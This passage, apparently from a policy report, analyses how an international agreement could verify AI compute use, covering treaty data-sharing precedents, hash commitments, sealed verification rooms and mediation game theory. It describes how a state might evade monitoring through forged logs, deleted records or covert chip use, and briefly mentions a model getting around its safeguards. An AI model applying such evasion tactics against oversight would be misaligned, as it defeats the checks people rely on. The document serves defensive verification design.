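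START I required unusually extensive sharing of missile test data. During a test, sensors on board the missile transmit readings, known as telemetry, that engineers use to judge its performance. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty required each side to hand over almost all of this telemetry, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. An AI agreement would need a similar provision, because chip logs are of little use to an analyst who does not know what the columns mean or which job names belong to which projects.

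The rule of full disclosure applied only between the two powers, which kept the more sensitive exchanges to themselves. A classified side agreement to START I covered coordinates and diagrams of the sites that held strategic arms, which neither side could publish without the other's consent. Under New START, the public mainly saw totals for each side, while the governments exchanged much more detailed data.

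New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but US officials reported that it stayed below the limits until the treaty expired, according to *After New START* (2026). They could judge this partly because satellites can count missile silos and submarines. Satellites would be a much weaker fallback if data stopped flowing under an AI agreement.

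New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had offered to observe the central limits for another year, but the United States did not respond. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. The association reported that month in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) that there were no binding limits and no active negotiations on new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking. The arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov argued, in a piece cited by Straight Arrow News, that an informal promise to respect the old limits would have been largely symbolic because it would not have restored inspections.

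The START treaties show that bitter rivals can accept mutual access to raw data for decades, but two features made this easier than it would be for AI. First, a country that receives missile telemetry does not get the missile, whereas one that receives a model checkpoint gets the model itself. Second, the treaties had two main parties with similar arsenals, and each received roughly as much data as it gave. They are therefore no guide to how an AI agreement should treat dozens of other members that give data and receive little.

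### Test-ban data for every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives every member equal access to all the monitoring data, both raw and processed. The treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories around the world. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material in the air. They send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, whose staff produce lists of detected events. The treaty leaves it to the members to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. It has not yet entered into force, so the network operates provisionally.

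This arrangement meets the demand for raw evidence without creating two classes of member. A small state can check an accusation made by a large one, and no official in Vienna can quietly remove an awkward reading. States can accept this because most of the data reveal little about anything except explosions, and a seismometer does not record a bomb's design. The nearest equivalent for AI would be readings of a data centre's power use, but sending every member the training code would spread the knowledge that the agreement is supposed to restrict.

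Equal access also does not guarantee that there will be data to see. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near the White Sea killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Within days, four Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive material stopped sending data to the test-ban organisation in Vienna. Lassina Zerbo, then its head, said the operators of the first two stations to stop had reported communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said sending the data was voluntary. Two of the stations resumed transmission later that month and began to send the backlog.

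Anyone with access to the network could see that the stations had stopped sending data, which a body that reported only findings might not have disclosed. But the open-access rule could not produce the missing readings, because it bound the staff in Vienna and Russia ran the stations. The duty in Article X(4) has the same limit. It stops the CTB from withholding A's logs, but A can still cut them off at the source and blame a faulty server. A may have more reason to do so if it knows that every log will go to B.

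### Whether rivals gain too much

The most obvious objection is that the inspecting body would regularly give each power intelligence about the other. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information, but several features of their plan reduce the harm. Intelligence agencies can probably already find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so listing these data centres in the register would reveal less than it seems to. Runs that need approval may use only techniques on the approved list, so their code should contain fewer valuable innovations than a leading company's code does today. Each power also gets information in return, which makes the exchange easier to defend at home.

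This approach could also start sooner than approaches that reveal less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still needed years of research. They argued that closer access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace the missing technology. Governments that thought the danger was only a year or two away might accept a loss of secrecy that they would refuse if they had time to build something better.

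These replies are weakest for military computing. The largest commercial sites may be known already, but the register also covers small clusters that a rival would struggle to find, and it would give their locations and chip types. Military planners could use the same list to choose targets that analysts use to check for violations. If one power later left the agreement, the other would keep what it had learned.

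Scher and colleagues regard some of this exposure as useful. They want states to concentrate chips in declared facilities partly because other states can then monitor the chips more easily and disable them if necessary, and this threat should deter a state from breaking the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, the same vulnerability gives a state a reason not to sign, because it refuses monitoring that would teach its rival enough to profit from attacking it.

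Which effect is stronger depends on whether the exposure is mutual and on what each power fears more. If both powers believe that a race to superintelligence would probably kill everyone, each may accept that the other can stop it from racing. Scher and colleagues assume that leaders have come to believe this, but concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that mainly fears its rival would see the register as a threat.

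Other members have a different complaint, because the rule has them supply evidence but gives them no part in judging it. Scher and colleagues reply that the structure reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other countries would gain access to AI chips and some protection from superintelligence, and those with enough bargaining power might negotiate a seat on the council. This may persuade many states to join, but it gives them no way to find out whether the two powers have agreed to overlook each other's violations. If they had, nobody else could make the council act under the consensus rule.

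Giving every member all the data would solve that problem but create a worse one. An agreement could instead follow the test-ban model for readings that reveal little, such as power use, and the START model for detailed logs. Smaller members could then at least check whether a site's power use matched its owner's declaration.

### What B would learn from the missing chip-hours

Suppose A and B are the two powers on the council. The CTB forwards A's monthly logs to B, whose analysts find the gap of 576,000 chip-hours themselves. They can also see which chips are missing and when, which the total would have hidden. If all 10,000 chips disappear from the logs for the same 57.6 hours, the most likely explanation is a fault in the logging system. If 800 particular chips are missing for the entire month, somebody may have set them aside for another job. Either pattern produces the same 8 per cent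 gap. B can compare either one with satellite images or intercepted messages from the same days.

A reveals much more than the size of the gap. B now knows how many chips the site has, how busy they are at each hour and how often they fail. If A's military used the missing 800 chips, B also has a good estimate of how much computing it needed. A could not claim an exemption for a secret training run, because any run above 10²² operations needs the approval of B's inspector. A might still have used the hours for permitted work other than training, such as running an existing model on classified material, but it would have to tell B more to prove that.

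B can raise its concern under Article XI. A must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If B acts as soon as the month ends and the hours keep disappearing at the same rate, A's explanation should arrive about a day before the missing hours add up to enough for a banned run. This is much better than the nuclear timetable, although B would lose that day if the CTB were slow to forward the logs.

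After a poor answer, B could request a challenge inspection, but the council has to approve one by consensus, and A sits on the council. The draft doesn't exclude the suspected party from the vote, so A could block both the inspection and a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. B would have the logs and its own analysis, but no agreed way to get inside the building. Its remaining options would be those in Article XII, which range from sanctions to an attack.

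If the gap appeared at a site in a third country, C, both A and B would receive the logs and could jointly order an inspection within a day. C's neighbours would learn of the gap only if A and B chose to tell them. If the gap were at A's site, C would have no right to the logs, even though a banned run there would endanger C as much as B.

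## The view that the inspected party should keep its data and prove compliance

A third group of proposals leaves the records with A and requires A to prove that they satisfy the agreement. A then doesn't have to trust anyone else with its records, as it would if a neutral body or a pair of powers held them. B receives answers to a few agreed questions and short codes that commit A to the contents of the records, but never the records themselves.

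### Why leave the records with A

If the inspected party keeps its own data, no outside custodian can leak it. An archive of every leading developer's source code and checkpoints would attract every capable spy agency, and its guards would have to stop all of them. Leaving the data with the inspected party also means that if the agreement later collapsed, a rival power would take away very little, because it would have received only verification codes and answers.

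A proof that revealed only compliance would also avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without making states or firms expose their secrets. The idea also has support in China, where Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's parameters or data.

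The inspected party also lacks the right to hand over some of the records. Baker and colleagues note that training data and users' prompts may include medical records or classified intelligence, and that even storing this data at the AI company could conflict with data protection rules.

The danger is that A ends up certifying itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Because B cannot see the records, it needs a way to know that A still has them, that A has not changed them, and that answers drawn from them are true.

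### Fixing a record without showing it

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one digit of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file, or find a second file with the same code. If A gives B the hash of a chip log in January and the log itself in June, B can check whether the log has changed since January by hashing it and comparing the two codes.

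A hash on its own does not hide a record that is easy to guess. If B knows that the record is just the number of chips at a site, it can hash every number up to a million within seconds and look for a match. A therefore adds a long random number, called a blinding value, before hashing. With H for the hash function, m for the record and r for the blinding value, A gives B

c = H(r, m)

and keeps r and m. If r has 256 random bits, B cannot guess it. To open the record later, A reveals r and m, and B checks that they produce c. The code c is called a cryptographic commitment.

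Suppose A has four AI sites and is willing to open its declaration for the first but not the third. A single commitment to the whole declaration would force A to open all of it or none. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, solve this with a tree of hashes, which lets A open each part separately.

| Site | Record | Commitment |
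|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 chips, commercial training | c₁ |
| 2 | 6,000 chips, cloud services | c₂ |
| 3 | 3,000 chips, military | c₃ |
| 4 | 1,000 chips, university research | c₄ |

A hashes the commitments in pairs and then hashes the two results:

left = H(c₁, c₂)

right = H(c₃, c₄)

root = H(left, right)

A gives B only the root. To open site 1, A reveals the site's record and blinding value, along with c₂ and the right-hand hash. B uses these to compute c₁, then the left-hand hash, then the root. If the result matches the root B already holds, the record was part of the original declaration. B learns nothing about the other three sites' contents. Inspectors can then visit site 1 and count the chips. If they find 12,000, A cannot claim that it originally declared 12,000.

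The method works for much longer lists, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to each proof. In a list of a million, A would reveal 20 hashes to open one entry.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed the escrow for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States had previously asked for a full declaration of weapons, materials and facilities at the outset, which North Korea could reasonably regard as a list of targets if talks collapsed. Under the escrow, North Korean diplomats could arrive with the root on a piece of paper. This would commit their government to a complete declaration that the Americans could not yet read, and the government would open it site by site as talks progressed.

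Their tree has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, spaced a little over a mile apart from north to south and slightly less from east to west. Most entries commit North Korea to the statement that nothing is there. The size of the tree therefore does not reveal how many sites exist (the paper's estimate is about 100 to 200). If the Americans suspect an undeclared site, they can name its coordinates and ask North Korea to open that entry. If the entry declares a site, the site can wait for its scheduled inspection, but an entry stating that nothing is there leads to a special inspection. Covering China at the same spacing would take about 3.6 million entries, which would fit in a tree of 22 levels.

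Each site's entry also has an outer layer, which gives the facility's type, location and status, and contains a further commitment to an inner layer of details such as the number of warheads. North Korea could open the outer layer months before the inner one. The entry also includes a random number from the other side, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. An AI agreement could put a site's location in the outer layer and its chip types and logs in the inner one. This would answer part of the military objection to the register of clusters in MIRI's draft, because A would commit to a list of its small military sites without yet giving B their locations.

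A commitment proves that A has not altered its declaration, but only inspection can show whether the declaration is true. If one of the four sites has a false entry and B picks two sites at random, B has a 50 per cent chance of visiting that site. If A chooses the order, it can leave that site until last. Philippe and colleagues accept that choosing sites at random would give more confidence, but expect that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

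Completeness is harder to establish, because A could leave out a fifth site and B can only ask about coordinates it already suspects. The North Korean plan also relies on a promise, monitored by satellite, not to move weapons between sites. Chips fit into ordinary lorries, so a declaration could soon be out of date. Philippe and colleagues suggest periodic commitments for such cases. The state signs each commitment and includes a hash of the previous one, which binds the state to the whole series.

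The hash function could also become insecure over time. Researchers have found two different documents that produce the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function, though experts had expected this for years. To guard against a weak function, each side can propose one it trusts, and the two sides can combine them so that the result is secure if either function is. This would suit two governments that distrust each other's technical standards.

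### Keeping the record where inspectors can reach it

A commitment is of little use if A can delete the record behind it. Inspectors who want to repeat a stretch of training need the original data, and those who want to check how a model was used need the prompts. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to storing such data, in which they list five options that an agreement could combine:

- Customers with small amounts of data could simply assert that their use complied, without storing anything for inspectors.
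- Larger customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request.
- The storage period could be short, "perhaps days", especially when checks find no discrepancy.
- The data could stay in the owner's own country, encrypted in a physically secure data centre, or both.
- The company could store only a small random sample. To stop it from choosing convenient records, the inspecting side would pick the sample from a list of hashes without seeing the data.

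Exempting small customers requires identity checks on some of them, because one large user might pose as many small ones. Sampling is technically complex, and a company that knows which records inspectors have picked may be able to manipulate the rest. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only around 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model on the data.

The appendix does not settle who would hold the encryption keys or what would happen if the data disappeared. Splitting the key between A and the inspecting body would prevent either from opening the data without the other. This would add little protection for A's own logs, since A wrote them and may have other copies, and a hash already exposes any change. It would matter more for readings from the inspectors' own sensors, or for recordings like the IAEA camera footage that Iran kept from 2021. If A could study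 these alone, it would learn what the inspectors can detect and what they miss.

There is disagreement over how long the inspected party should keep its records. Keeping them for only a few days limits the damage from a break-in. But Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with better software, so that a cheat has to anticipate every future detection method. That would require the inspected party to keep the records for months or years. An agreement could require it to keep a small random sample for years and delete the rest soon after each check, which would preserve some of the deterrent and most of the privacy.

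### Getting an answer without taking the record

Confidential computing, a security feature of some processors, would allow A and B to analyse stored records together. Both sides first read the program that will run. Each then supplies its data in encrypted form, and only that program on that particular chip can decrypt it. The chip runs the program and signs the result. B does not see A's model, and A does not see B's tests, which it might otherwise prepare for. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this approach with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group.

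Rival governments would have much more reason to attack the chip than the partners in that pilot had. It would sit in A's building, and its maker might be a company that one side distrusts. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across confidential computing and related products from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

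A trusted cluster is a small set of computers, separate from A's working chips, that B supplies, guards and operates in a room whose exits A controls. A supervises the cluster's use, blocks radio signals and unauthorised cables, and checks that operators leave with nothing but the agreed result. This lets each side guard against what it fears most, which is false results for B and leaks for A.

Cankaya doubts that two rivals can ever trust the same complex chip. He writes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his design, A, B and a third party each install their own computers inside A's data centre, cut off from outside networks, and nothing leaves until the computers agree. MIRI, whose draft treaty gives two powers all the data, published the design as a working paper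 in June 2026.

| Design | Who supplies the computers | Who checks the code | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | A, using its own AI chips | Both sides read the program in advance | Both must trust the chip and its maker |
| Trusted cluster | B | A can read B's tests, or let B hide them and limit the output | B's computers handle A's secrets |
| Cankaya's design | A, B and a third party, separately | Simple controllers can require signatures from both sides | One room holds several rivals' computers |

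Cankaya follows a single request to an AI model through his system:

1. The request and the model's reply pass through a network tap, a simple device on the cable that hashes all the traffic without interpreting it. The hashes go to both A and B.
2. A recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a list of what each part contains.
3. Later, B chooses some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the sealed room over a one-way link.
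4. A supplies the matching traffic, with details such as the model and software version.
5. Each party's computers hash the traffic and compare the results with the codes from step 1.
6. They run the model again on the same request and check that it gives the same reply. They then apply the agreed test, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
7. If all the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room through equipment that removes any hidden signal. Both A and B see it.

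The taps make this stronger than a declaration because A does not choose what to hash, so it cannot leave out an embarrassing request or write a false log before committing to it. The check can also use fast chips that B distrusts. B's simple controller gives these chips the inputs but not A's claimed reply, so they cannot copy it.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways the process can fail. If A's traffic is missing or does not match its hash, A has failed the challenge. If the repeated calculation gives a different reply, A may have lied about the work or the equipment may be faulty, and someone has to investigate. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and someone has to investigate the disagreement. B could make its computer fail on purpose, since each failure can signal one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes a limit on how many failures the parties tolerate.

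Short answers protect large secrets far better than small ones. A model with a trillion eight-bit parameters contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so smuggling it out through a million yes-or-no answers a day would take about 22,000 years. But a few answers could reveal the number of chips at a site or describe a useful trick from the training code.

With a zero-knowledge proof, B would not need its own computers in the building. The proof lets A convince B that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the data used. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for every request, but random checks need only a few hundred or a few thousand proofs. However, standard systems reveal the model's architecture, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips. Dong's claim that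 cryptography can already do this is true in principle, but the engineering for leading models is unfinished.

### What engineers have built so far

Hashing is mature and needs few resources, but connecting hashes to what chips actually did is much less mature and needs far more. Cankaya considers fast hashing on simple hardware mostly solved as a research problem but knows of no commercial product, and he has published his design partly to find its flaws. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that rivals could probably still get around both on-chip features and external monitoring devices, and they listed trusted clusters among the things nobody had built yet.

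Some of that work has begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the company is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines network taps with repeated calculations. Amodo also reports that another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field. Monitoring one rack is also much easier than monitoring 10,000 chips in a building controlled by a hostile government.

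In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a broader assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Ordinary audits and inspections are forms of oversight, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs fit most naturally into the proof-based category, and taps and trusted clusters into the infrastructure-based one. The paper describes the approaches as complementary. In the four-site example, proofs about the declared sites would not reveal an undeclared fifth, so they would need to be combined with other methods. Shih, Song and colleagues also judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

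An agreement signed soon could therefore use commitments and local storage right away, but people would have to do most of the analysis until the sealed rooms had survived serious attempts to break them.

### If A stalls, deletes or refuses

Leaving the records with A gives A power over the evidence, much as companies have power over the auditors they let in. If a log shows a banned run, A can claim that a disk failed and the log was lost. Commitments cannot prevent this, but B would know that A once had a record it now cannot produce, because B holds the record's hash.

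If the penalty for a proven violation were 100 and the penalty for a missing record only 20, A would delete every incriminating record. To prevent this, the agreement would have to treat an unexplained loss about as severely as the violation it might conceal. Baker and colleagues note that refusal to cooperate could itself count as a breach, and that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming that a refusal hides a violation. The same rule could cover delay if A had a fixed number of hours to answer each challenge, after which the record would count as missing.

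Such a rule would be unfair if honest accidents were common, but cheap storage makes them avoidable. If A keeps three copies in different buildings, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, A will lose all three by accident about once in a million months, so disk failure would be a weak excuse for missing data. A fire or cyberattack could still destroy several copies together, and a faulty tap could produce a hash that no genuine record matches. Cankaya wants A and B to agree in advance on how to investigate each mismatch and decide whether it came from error or malice. He leaves the design of the investigation open because he considers it partly a political question.

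Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computers involved, and partial penalties. The pause is especially useful against delay, because A gains nothing by searching slowly for its records if the suspect chips stay off until it finds them.

These rules are effective against a government that wants to appear compliant. Cankaya assumes such an opponent, one that will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. A government that has decided to leave the agreement will not mind failing a challenge, and it can shut the sealed room and keep everything in it. B gets a valuable immediate warning but has no archive of A's logs to show how far A has got. Under MIRI's duty to share everything, B would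 have that archive.

B would also find it harder to persuade others. A government that asked its allies for sanctions, or considered an attack under Article XII of MIRI's draft, would have to explain that a code had failed to match. An encrypted copy stored outside A's territory, with the key split among several countries, would help. But it would weaken the main advantage of the approach, and Cankaya's design doesn't allow it, because confidential data must stay inside the building even when encrypted.

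### Two answers about the missing chip-hours

Suppose A has committed to its chip count and sends B a hash of its logs every hour. At the end of the month, computers in the sealed room find the gap of 576,000 chip-hours but do not release that figure. The agreement allows two questions: whether the missing hours could have held a banned run, and whether they could have held a run that A had a duty to report. At an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the answer is no to the first and yes to the second.

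B now knows that the gap is between about 6,900 and 694,000 chip-hours, but not the size of the site or the percentage missing. A neutral body could have given B the same two answers, but only after its staff had read the logs. The limit on questions matters because if B could keep asking whether the gap was above a number of its choice, each answer would halve the range, and 23 questions would be enough to find the exact figure among 7.2 million.

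The second answer requires an explanation. If A blames a crashed logging server, the room can check the power readings for those hours and report whether the chips were idle. If the chips were busy, the taps will have kept hashing traffic after the server crashed, and A must supply the traffic behind those hashes. Blaming a broken tap would not help A either, because B would have noticed within the hour that the codes had stopped.

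All this assumes that A still has the records. If A keeps them for only seven days, the evidence for the first 23 days of the month will be gone before anyone calculates the gap. A monthly count, with five days for A's explanation as in MIRI's draft, would require A to store records for at least 35 days. A daily count would allow a much shorter period.

A careful cheat would leave no gap and would fill the 576,000 hours with false entries instead. If B checks n chip-hours at random and 8 per cent are false, its chance of picking at least one false entry is

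1 − 0.92ⁿ

With 36 checks this reaches 95 per cent. B needs no more checks for a larger site, so the method is practical for very large data centres. But the 95 per cent figure assumes that repeating the work exposes every forgery, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct records of work it never did that still pass the test.

The hardest case is again A's military. The room could confirm that the missing hours were spent running an existing model rather than training a new one, without telling B what the model was doing. But A would first have to put classified material on computers that B had built and rely on the sealed room to contain it. A's generals might prefer to rely on a few neutral engineers until zero-knowledge proofs are fast and complete enough to replace B's computers.

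This approach lets other members see more than MIRI's draft does. C can receive the same hashes and the same two answers as B, at the same moment. Neither the hashes nor the answers reveal A's logs, so A has little reason to object to C having them. C would still have to trust the room, but its own engineers could supply the third set of computers.

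## The view that a neutral body may tell one party what it withholds from another

On a fourth view, a neutral body should be free to tell one party what it temporarily withholds from the others. Sending B and C the same two answers at the same moment is fair, but it can be a poor rule in an emergency. Suppose inspectors at A's site find a copy of a model that A stole from a company in B. B needs to know at once so that it can close the breach. C has little use for the news, and early notice would give A time to move the copy. The neutral body could therefore tell B and, for the time being, say nothing to A or C.

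On this view, the body may withhold information from a party but may not lie to it. If it told A that A's logs had raised no concerns while warning B about them, neither party could rely on its later assurances.

### Four reasons to tell one side

Warning the likely victim of a violation is the easiest to justify, because it gives the victim time to protect itself. But most violations of an AI agreement have no single victim. Article XII of MIRI's draft treats superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party, so a body that found a secret run in A and warned only B would leave C exposed to the same danger. A false warning might also prompt B to start a secret run of its own.

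Even a true warning can hurt the party that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game with two equally likely states, in which an AI adviser can privately tell a defender which one is real. With the adviser, the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2. Accurate information cannot harm someone who decides alone, so the loss must come from how the other player behaves once it expects the defender to know the state.

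A body might also answer one party's request for clarification. If B asks whether a jump in power use at A's site on a certain night was a training run, the question reveals that B was watching the site that night. A private answer protects B's methods and may settle the suspicion before B makes a public accusation. But a party can use a series of narrow questions to extract a figure that the body would never disclose in full. C has no satellites to prompt such questions, so it would learn nothing.

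The body will sometimes need help interpreting its data. Few states employ people who can tell a faulty log from a forged one, and a body without them may have to share the log or risk misreading it. The states best able to help are also the ones that would gain most from A's secrets. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, had this problem when it shared material with governments. The body could reduce the risk by bringing the foreign analysts to the data and removing the site's name. It could also mix in some logs whose explanation it already knows, to detect incompetent or biased analysts.

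The case for revealing who is ahead is the weakest. A body could calm a government that wrongly believed it was losing, but if it spoke only when the news was good, its silence would reveal bad news. If it told B "you are not behind" in January and February and said nothing in March, B would conclude that it had fallen behind. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* gives a similar example, in which an adviser that can prove a defender is strong will do so, because the proof deters an attack. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness, and on average the defender does worse than it would without the adviser. The adviser could remove this harm by committing in advance to reveal nothing, and an inspecting body could do the same by ruling out all comparisons between the parties.

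### How a mediator gains by blurring

Economists have a more general argument for letting a neutral party withhold information. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model two players who dispute a prize that a war would partly destroy. Each player privately knows whether it is strong or weak. A mediator with no information of its own hears from each player in private, then either proposes a division of the prize or walks out. It cannot enforce its proposal, and war follows if it walks out or if either player refuses.

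*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives a numerical example of how this works. The prize is worth 100, but only 70 after a war. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and players of equal strength get 35 each. Each player is equally likely to be strong or weak. Offering 50 to both would fail, because a strong player expects 52.5 from a war (half of 70 plus half of 35).

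The best mediator announces the following rules in advance:

| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and 50 each with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each with probability 1/2, and otherwise walks out |

Consider a strong player who hears a proposal of 50 each. Its opponent may be strong, or may be a weak player whose weakness the mediator has chosen to hide. The chance that the opponent is weak is

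(3/8) ÷ (3/8 + 1/2) = 3/7

so a war is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50. The player gains nothing by fighting and accepts. Had it known that its opponent was weak, it would have fought for 70.

A weak player has no reason to lie either, because it expects 43.75 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong. Claiming to be strong gets it more from weak opponents but risks a walkout and a ruinous war against strong ones. War therefore breaks out only when both players are strong and the mediator walks out, which happens one time in eight.

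If the players told each other the truth directly, a strong player would always demand 70 from a weak one. Weak players would then be so tempted to claim to be strong that, to keep them honest, two players who both made the claim would have to fight four times in five. Under Hörner and colleagues' conditions, the best honest direct talks keep the peace only 80 per cent of the time with these numbers. Their main result is that the mediator does as well as an arbitrator who could impose a settlement. An arbitrator would give the strong player 62.5 against a weak one, and the mediator reaches the same average by sometimes proposing 70 and sometimes 50.

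The result is fragile. Casella and colleagues ran the game with 144 people, mostly students, and a computer as mediator. When players had even odds of being strong, 57 per cent of weak players admitted their weakness to the computer, but only 31 per cent did so directly to an opponent. Confidentiality made people more honest, but peace was no more frequent. A strong player is exactly indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting, so a little dishonesty by others is enough to change its choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, fighting is worth about 50.3 to a strong player, so it should refuse the 50.

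### Where an AI inspectorate differs from the mediator

The mediator in this model makes the same proposal to both players and never gives one side extra information. It hides only what each player has confided about itself. The theory therefore supports keeping A's secrets from B, but not giving B a private warning.

An AI inspectorate would also break several of the model's assumptions. It would get its own information from logs and sensors, whether or not A chose to disclose it. Hörner and colleagues cite other research suggesting that a mediator with its own information may be more credible if it is somewhat biased, which is a problem for a body that must appear neutral. In the model, the mediator must also be willing to walk out even when it knows that war will follow. An inspectorate with a duty to prevent a dangerous race could hardly promise to abandon its work at random, and Hörner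 and colleagues concede that a mediator who cannot make that commitment may do no better than direct talks.

An inspectorate would find this blurring hard to copy. A mediator can decide at random whether to propose 50, because a proposal is not a statement of fact, but an inspectorate that decided at random whether to report a gap would issue unreliable findings. The players in the model also meet only once, while an inspectorate would report every month, so B could compare reports and gradually work out what lay behind them.

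The advantage of private mediation also depends on what each side hides. In the model, each side hides its strength, which affects what the other would gain from a war. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in private mediation when each side hides only its own cost of fighting. Hörner and colleagues also mention that the World Trade Organization requires disputants' communications to be fully open. An inspectorate that has to decide whether A broke a rule is closer to the WTO's dispute procedure than to peace mediation.

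One part of the theory does carry over. If A has an innocent but embarrassing explanation for a gap, such as permitted military work, it is more likely to give it to a body that will not repeat it, just as weak players were more honest with the computer.

### Disclosure on condition

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) does not use a mediator. In its example, one country is about to go to war over territory because it does not know how strong the other is. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country gains 2 from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 3 from one on the other place. While it has to guess, an attack is worth −0.5 on average, so it holds back. After an inspection, an attack is worth 2. The second country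 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If it is strong but the first country thinks this unlikely, they fight a war that both could have avoided.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side binds itself through a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other side's device. The second country's program reveals its strength and its weak point only if the first country's program will make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment. It must withhold the information because a country that had exposed its weak point would be easier to exploit while punishing the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it.

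Governments cannot bind themselves in this way, and DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on the cooperation possible with abilities that current systems lack. A body could withhold A's site list until B signed a promise not to use it for choosing targets, but it could not make B forget the list later. A body can enforce conditions on the exchange itself much more easily. For example, it could hold A's figures until B had deposited equivalent figures about its own sites, then send both sets at once.

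### The Director-General's discretion

Article XIII(3) of MIRI's draft comes closest to a general power of selective disclosure. It allows the CTB, the draft's inspecting body, to share "detailed information" with member states or the public whenever its Director-General judges that this may be needed to reduce the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity. The clause does not require the CTB to tell every party, so the Director-General could inform one government or a few. The duty to give the United States and China everything still applies, so the Director-General cannot use the clause to favour one over the other.

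The scope of the power is unclear. The clause belongs to an article about testing AI models, as it did in the earlier version, *Article XIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. "Detailed information" could therefore mean only test results, though a broader reading would include chip logs and the locations of sites.

The threshold is also low, because the Director-General need only judge that disclosure *may* be necessary, and almost any news about a dangerous model could meet that test. But a detailed account of how a model got around its safeguards might help imitators as much as defenders, in which case disclosure would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

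Few people could check the judgement. Under Article III, either power can veto the CTB's decisions, but a veto is useless once the information is out, and the clause does not require advance notice. The council can recall the Director-General, but it takes its active decisions by consensus, so one aggrieved power probably could not force a recall alone. That power could, however, refuse the Director-General a second four-year term, so a Director-General who wanted to be reappointed would have good reason not to embarrass either power. The public could judge the decision only by seeing the evidence, and by then the disclosure would have happened.

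The draft is stricter about other emergency actions. If the Director-General urgently changes a limit on training, the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A state that sabotages or bombs a data centre must publish a statement of its purpose, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Article XIII(3) sets no comparable check on disclosure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that public disclosure is in tension with the draft's confidentiality rules, and reply that the IAEA's secrecy duty has not stopped it from publishing detailed reports. But the IAEA needs the consent of the states concerned before it publishes even summaries of the material it safeguards there, so its practice is a poor precedent for letting one official decide what to disclose.

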